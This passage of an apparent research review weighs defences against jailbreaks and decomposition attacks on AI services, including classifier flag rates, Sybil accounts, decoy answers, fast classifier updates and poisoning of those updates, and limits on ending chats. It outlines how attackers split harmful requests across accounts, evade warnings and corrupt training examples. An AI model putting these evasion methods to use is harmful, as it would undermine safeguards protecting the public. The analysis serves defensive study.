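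The 1% cap is also open to dispute. In one simulation, matching requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, and the policy with exact knowledge wrongly blocked 0.0155% of all harmless traffic. Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so a provider worried about a catastrophe might well accept a rate of 0.0155%. The researchers object that adding unrelated traffic lowers any policy's measured block rate without changing whom it refuses. A security engineer who needed one of these functions would still have about a one in four chance of being blocked.

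### Do the limits apply to ordinary jailbreaks?

The proofs don't apply directly to ordinary jailbreaks, because they cover only requests that a service should allow when each is judged on its own. An ordinary jailbreak produces a harmful answer within one exchange, and a good enough classifier could block that exchange regardless of who sent it. If almost no honest user wants the same answer, D is close to zero and blocking the answer does little harm to honest users.

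Classifiers offer some defence because they can check an exchange for harmful content without linking the account to a person, though they can still miss it. During more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a technique that got all eight target answers past the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

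Some of Anthropic's testers scattered a harmful question through a long prompt and had the model put it back together. The request and answer together often contain enough evidence for a classifier to catch this, without any information about the account. In a decomposition attack, however, the attacker combines the parts on their own computer, where the provider can't see the result.

Disguising a request can also make the answers worse. One such technique reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. Decomposition avoids this loss because each request is acceptable without disguise, but the attacker still has to divide the task and assemble the answers correctly.

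Attackers can get past both kinds of defence by learning from which requests are allowed and which are blocked. Davies and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of queries to defeat leading classifiers this way, and they recommend monitoring large batches of requests because the search triggers so many flags. The decomposition attacks on new kinds of task took only about 3.5 to 5.4 requests each on average, even with up to five attempts per part. The attacker had first observed 2,048 decisions on other tasks, but could reuse what it learned from them. A handful of ordinary-looking requests gives a monitor far less evidence of an attack than a long search does.

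Many requests fall between these cases. A security professional and a criminal may ask for the same code to exploit a software flaw, and the text may not show which of them is asking. The provider then faces the two-worlds problem with a single request, because it can't see how the person will use the answer.

Better classifiers also give attackers more reason to switch to decomposition. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, split each of 600 harmful aims into five harmless-looking questions and put them to eight models. The models answered without even a partial refusal about 90% of the time. In two model families, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined. The main test only compared the combined answers with each other, so it doesn't show how often they would have enabled real harm.

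### The Sybil problem

The same identity problem arises in peer-to-peer networks, where participants' computers share work such as storing files. A network may keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or its owner cheats, but the copies offer no protection if one attacker is posing as all of them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research named this kind of attack and proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under assumptions that are unrealistic for a large network.

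Suppose a network admits a participant only after a test that uses up some resource, such as solving a computing puzzle. He proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. A service that wants to admit people with old phones must therefore set a test that somebody with a data centre can pass thousands of times.

Unless all participants take the test at the same moment, an attacker can use one computer to pass it any number of times under different names. People open accounts with an AI service at different times, so a puzzle at sign-up can slow an attacker down but can't cap the number of accounts. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't cap it either, because an attacker who controls enough identities can use them to vouch for any number of others.

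Douceur also warns that a system may implicitly depend on an authority, for example when it identifies machines by their internet addresses. A phone check likewise depends on phone companies, and it limits the number of accounts only as far as those companies limit how many numbers one person can use.

### Remedies

A provider can overcome these limits if it has evidence from outside the requests, or if it controls what people can do with the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists reliable linkage, a cost for new identities and control over the use of answers as possible remedies, but doesn't test how well they work in practice.

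#### Linking accounts without revealing names

A provider can reliably link accounts to the same person without knowing that person's name. Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person a single pseudonym for each online community. The intermediary checks who the person is, but signs the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. An AI service could then keep one record for each person, and a banned user couldn't get a second pseudonym without using another person's identity.

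Some privacy tools limit abuse without providing this linkage. *STAR* (2026) describes a system that limits how often each registered user can log in but prevents anyone from connecting one login with another. If the limit is K logins in a given period, an attacker with N registrations gets at most K × N. This would hinder a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries, but would do little against a decomposition attack that needs five. Because the service couldn't connect the logins, it also couldn't detect that one person was collecting all the parts.

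#### Charging for new identities

The price of an account has a similarly uneven effect. If the attacker uses a new account for every request, each decomposition attack in the experiment would cost less than $6 at $1 per account. Even at the illustrative price of $50 for a verified account, each would cost about $170 to $270. The same prices would add far more to the cost of the long jailbreak search described earlier, because it would use up thousands of accounts.

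A higher fee would also exclude honest users before it stopped a rich attacker. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters 100 times less to wealthy participants than to poor ones, so a fee large enough to keep the wealthy honest drives the poor away.

#### Controlling how people use the answers

A provider could also restrict some capabilities to authorised customers, or let customers run certain code only in an environment it supervises. It might then see an attacker combine the parts of an attack, which it can't see when the attacker combines them elsewhere. This works better for software than for information, because anyone who can read instructions can also copy them.

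## Are there better responses to a detected attempt than ending the chat?

Ending a chat reveals to the attacker that the service noticed something, and is often only a minor setback for them. Some other responses to a jailbreak attempt reveal less or have longer-lasting effects. The table compares six responses based on how each one works. Researchers have tested only some of them.

| Response | What the attacker learns | What it costs the attacker | Effect on an honest user caught by mistake |
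|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | This prompt failed | One attempt | Knows at once, and can reword the request or look elsewhere |
| Ending the chat | The service noticed something in this chat | The preparation in the thread, unless branching is possible | Loses the thread or has to branch from it |
| Slowing replies | Little, if replies are sometimes slow anyway | Time | Waits without knowing why |
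| Delayed account action | Nothing at first, and later only that some past message broke the rules | An account | May lose the account without knowing which message was the cause |
| Misleading answer | Something false | Time, and sometimes the whole search | Gets false information and may act on it |
| Updating the safeguard | Eventually, that an old prompt has stopped working | The jailbreak | Nothing, unless the update blocks more harmless requests |

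### Refusals, delays and late bans

An open refusal is the fairest response to an honest user, but it gives an automated search useful feedback. Blocking every related request, as Sabolić and colleagues did, removes that feedback without deceiving anybody. However, it blocks more harmless requests, and it didn't stop attackers who adapted to it.

Slowing replies does little by itself. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines delays with vague and misleading replies, and takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange. At 1.5 seconds, someone who types 100 prompts by hand loses two and a half minutes. A search of 660,000 queries, the number Davies and colleagues needed against Anthropic's classifiers, would take an extra 11 days with one query at a time, but less than three extra hours with 100 at once. The *HoneyTrap* researchers tested the delays only in combination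 with misleading replies, so their results don't show what delays achieve alone.

Delaying a ban hides what triggered it. If a provider bans an account immediately after its 20th flagged request, an attacker can learn the threshold by losing one account. If the ban comes several days later, the attacker can't tell which requests counted. The delay also gives a human reviewer time to catch mistakes. But it lets the attacker make many more attempts from each account, and throttling the account in the meantime to slow the search reveals that the provider has noticed.

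### Misleading answers

Automated searches such as PAIR stop when a judge model finds an answer harmful enough. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, try to fool this judge. Their system, ProAct, works in three steps:

1. A model checks whether the protected model has refused a request for safety reasons. If not, the user gets the ordinary answer.
2. After a refusal, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a decoy, which is a harmless answer that looks like a successful jailbreak.
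3. A third model judges the decoy. If it isn't convinced, the second model tries again, up to a set limit.

ProAct looks for an answer that the attacker's judge accepts as harmful but that isn't really harmful. It works only if the judge makes such mistakes.

The researchers tested four automated attacks on six models, using four sets of harmful requests. The table gives some of the results for JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests. Each cell shows the attack success rate without ProAct and then with it.

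| Attack | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0% → 0% | 45% → 1% | 2% → 0% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 0% → 0% | 68% → 9% | 2% → 0% |
| DAGR (single messages) | 78% → 14% | 88% → 33% | 38% → 6% |
| X-Teaming (whole conversations) | 79% → 69% | 94% → 28% | 37% → 18% |

ProAct nearly eliminated the weaker attacks, but had much less effect on X-Teaming against some models. It can't help when the protected model answers a harmful request without refusing first. Combining it with a filter that checks answers worked better. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests with the filter alone, depending on the request set, and adding ProAct cut this to between 0% and 2%.

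Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to run the attacks and to write and check the decoys, which may have made the decoys unusually convincing to the attacker. But in a separate test, the newer GPT-5 also rated 100 decoys as highly compliant, giving them an average of 4.52 out of 5.

#### Attackers who expect decoys

*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a different defence, distinguishes attackers who don't know a defence exists, attackers who know it exists, and attackers who know its exact rules. The ProAct researchers tested only the first kind, because they ran each attack with its original settings. This is a serious gap. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that several defences looked strong on fixed tests but failed once attackers could adapt.

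An attacker who knows about the decoy answers has no reason to stop at the first apparent success. They can check the answer more carefully and, if it is fake, continue the search. The decoy then delays them only for as long as the check takes.

Decoys could still make the search slower by making its feedback less reliable. Suppose the attacker can tell a decoy from a real answer with accuracy a, and mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Information theory limits what each reply can reveal to

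1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

If an attacker can tell decoys from real answers with 90% accuracy, each reply carries at most 0.53 bits instead of one, so the attacker needs about twice as many queries to learn the same amount as without decoys. At 60% accuracy, the limit falls to 0.03 bits and the attacker needs about 34 times as many. Decoys therefore offer lasting protection only if attackers who know about them still find them very hard to recognise. The experiments didn't test whether they do.

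*HoneyTrap* has a similar gap. Li and colleagues tested it with 100 attack dialogues of three to ten turns. On average, the attacks succeeded 6% to 14% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 26% for the best of four other defences on each model. They also report low success rates for "adaptive" attackers, but these attackers used a prepared set of single messages and did not respond to the defence. The target models were also old, and the newest was from 2024.

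In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) propose adding bait questions that lead attackers to reveal their aims. Their first experiment included no harmless conversations, so it can't show how the questions would affect honest users.

#### The case against decoys

ProAct can't distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones. If the model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, the nurse gets a decoy. After an open refusal, the nurse would know to look elsewhere, but a convincing false answer could harm a patient. The instructions for writing decoys increase that risk because they forbid any hint that the content doesn't work.

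Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct has no effect on usefulness, based on a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions, such as those on length and format. That test doesn't measure the harm to users when the model refuses their harmless requests. The harmless conversations in the *HoneyTrap* experiment were also mostly ordinary writing, maths and coding tasks.

On a real service, most people who receive decoys might be honest. Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million. If 50 of those came from attackers, answering every flagged request with a decoy would deceive honest users 450 times.

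The idea of giving decoy answers comes from honeypots in network security, which are fake systems that attract intruders. A honeypot rarely deceives honest people because they have no reason to use it. But a chatbot gives decoys through the same interface it uses to answer everyone else, so people who know about the practice may start to doubt its real answers too.

Decoys may also conflict with a provider's own rules. A company that promises its AI won't deceive users would have to break that promise or make a public exception, which would alert attackers. Having a separate model write the decoys doesn't solve this, because the user is still talking to one product.

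The safest decoys may also be the easiest to recognise. Many of ProAct's decoys are strings of emojis or code that supposedly contain hidden instructions. These can fool an automated judge, but a person who tries to decode them will soon find that they are meaningless. Realistic false instructions would fool more people, but they could accidentally include something dangerous or injure somebody who followed them.

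Safety testers might also report decoys as successful jailbreaks and send the provider looking for weaknesses that don't exist. The provider could exempt testers it has authorised, but not independent researchers it doesn't know about.

Decoys are easiest to justify against an account that has already sent hundreds of near-copies of a refused request, since an honest explanation is unlikely. Even then, blocking all related requests would disrupt the search for a working prompt without lying to anyone.

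### Updating the safeguard

A provider can also use detected attempts to improve its classifier. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. They gave a language model one successful example of each kind and had it write up to 1,000 variations aimed at different harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on these variations together with harmless requests.

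Averaged over three protected models, this cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions that the classifier had not encountered by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they included the variations. The share of harmless requests blocked rose only slightly.

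The altered versions imitated attackers who adapt, but the researchers had prepared these versions in advance, so no attacker studied the updated classifier and responded to it. Peng and colleagues left that test to later work, and warned that an attacker who knew the method might be able to exploit it.

#### Faster updates

Later systems update faster or with less human work. The defence in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) updates while the attack is still under way. A small model rewrites every prompt before the protected model reads it. Whenever the protected model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the small model to make refusals of similar prompts more likely. In one test, an iterative attack called AutoDAN succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 40% with the rewriting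 model alone and 23% with live updates added.

The main experiments used existing iterative attacks, which revised their prompts but were not designed to defeat this defence. Treating every refusal as correct could also reinforce mistakes. Kaneko and colleagues counter this by regularly retraining on known harmless prompts, and report better answers on ordinary tasks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. After staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. Half the examples are harmless, and some of these closely resemble the attack, to teach the classifier not to block everything that looks similar. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for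 the old manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. Another recent design, *GuardrailAgent* (2026), updates the reference libraries that its AI agents consult.

Clymer and colleagues assumed daily updates in their hypothetical safety case, and Sangfor's results show that these are realistic for at least one company. But before an update, Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique from customers, their own tests, research papers and online forums. They might never notice a private jailbreak that one careful attacker uses a few times.

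#### How much access does an update remove?

Suppose an attacker needs S hours to find a jailbreak, and the provider blocks it U hours after its first use. If the attacker then has to start again, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

U / (S + U).

If an attacker takes seven hours to find a jailbreak and an update blocks it 20 hours later, the attacker has access 74% of the time. If better safeguards raise the search time to ten days, the share falls to 8%. Fast updates therefore work best when jailbreaks are already hard to find. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such updates come too late if the attacker needs only one answer.

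Chats that Claude ends would probably not be the most useful examples for updates, because the provider most needs to find jailbreaks that worked, and Claude is less likely to end a chat in which one has worked.

#### Attacks on the update process

Automatic updates create a new weakness, because attackers supply some of the training examples. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who knew how Rapid Response works. They showed that an attacker can corrupt the examples so that the updated classifier blocks harmless requests or misses later jailbreaks. They also report that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards against the most dangerous misuse.

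In experiments on a publicly available classifier, not Anthropic's own, corrupting 1% of the training data was enough to make the classifier block up to 100% of harmless requests of a chosen type, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. A provider can test each update before release, but a general test may miss damage confined to one subject. A provider that retrains its classifier every day has less time to look for it.

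### Stricter ways to end a chat

A provider could also continue ending conversations but make the measure harder to get around. The effects in the table are inferences from how the tool works, not measured results.

| Stricter rule | Attacker it would slow | Attacker it would miss | Honest user it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branching from an ended chat | Someone who needs long preparation | Someone whose attempt fits into one message | Someone with weeks of work in the thread |
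| A waiting period for the whole account | Someone with one account | Someone with many accounts | Someone in a crisis |
| Counting ended chats toward account review | Someone who repeats openly harmful demands | Someone who leaves before Claude ends the chat | An independent safety tester |

#### No branching

A ban on branching would stop users from editing an earlier message to continue from that point, so an attacker would have to repeat any preparation in a new chat after Claude ends the old one. If an attack needs four turns of preparation and Claude ends the chat after three failed attempts, the ban raises the attacker's average from one turn per further attempt to 2.3, because every three attempts take seven turns. The ban would also have to cover edits made before the chat ends, because Claude warns users first and an attacker could branch after the warning.

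Anthropic allows branching so that users don't lose long conversations. Without it, a novelist who has developed a plot with Claude for weeks could lose the whole exchange after one angry evening. But Anthropic can't save the novelist's work while deleting an attacker's preparation, because both consist of earlier messages.

Letting users copy the text into a new chat is a reasonable compromise. An attacker could do the same, but the pasted text would reach the safety classifier all at once.

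#### A waiting period

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt and five attempts per chat goes through about 19 ended chats on average before succeeding. A one-hour wait after each ended chat adds about 19 hours, and a one-day wait adds about 19 days. Using ten accounts in parallel cuts these delays to about a tenth.

A long waiting period could seriously harm someone in a crisis if Claude, despite its instructions, mistook their anger for abuse. A day-long block could leave them with nobody to talk to, so people should still be able to get crisis support during any waiting period.

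Short waits that grow with repetition would be fairer. If the first wait is five minutes and each later one is twice as long, a user whose chat ends once by mistake loses five minutes, while an attacker whose chat ends ten times waits about 85 hours in total. The attacker would still have made 50 attempts by then, with a 39% chance that at least one would work, so developers would also need to make each attempt less likely to succeed.

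#### Counting ended chats

A rule that counts ended chats, like the one OpenAI plans for apparent fixation on violence, is the least harmful of the three because it would not affect a user whose chat ends once by mistake.

The count would need to exclude chats that users asked Claude to end and chats that ended only because of insults. Independent safety testers may cause many endings in a week, and a reviewer would need to see the context to tell them apart from attackers. Authorised testers could register their accounts beforehand.

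Attackers could keep their count of ended chats at zero by leaving when Claude warns them. Counting warnings too would catch more attackers, but also more people who respond to the warning as intended, by stopping. Reviews also reduce privacy. Someone who has described suicidal thoughts may stop asking for help if they fear that an ended chat will lead an employee to read the conversation. The provider could reduce that risk by showing reviewers only the messages that led to the ending.
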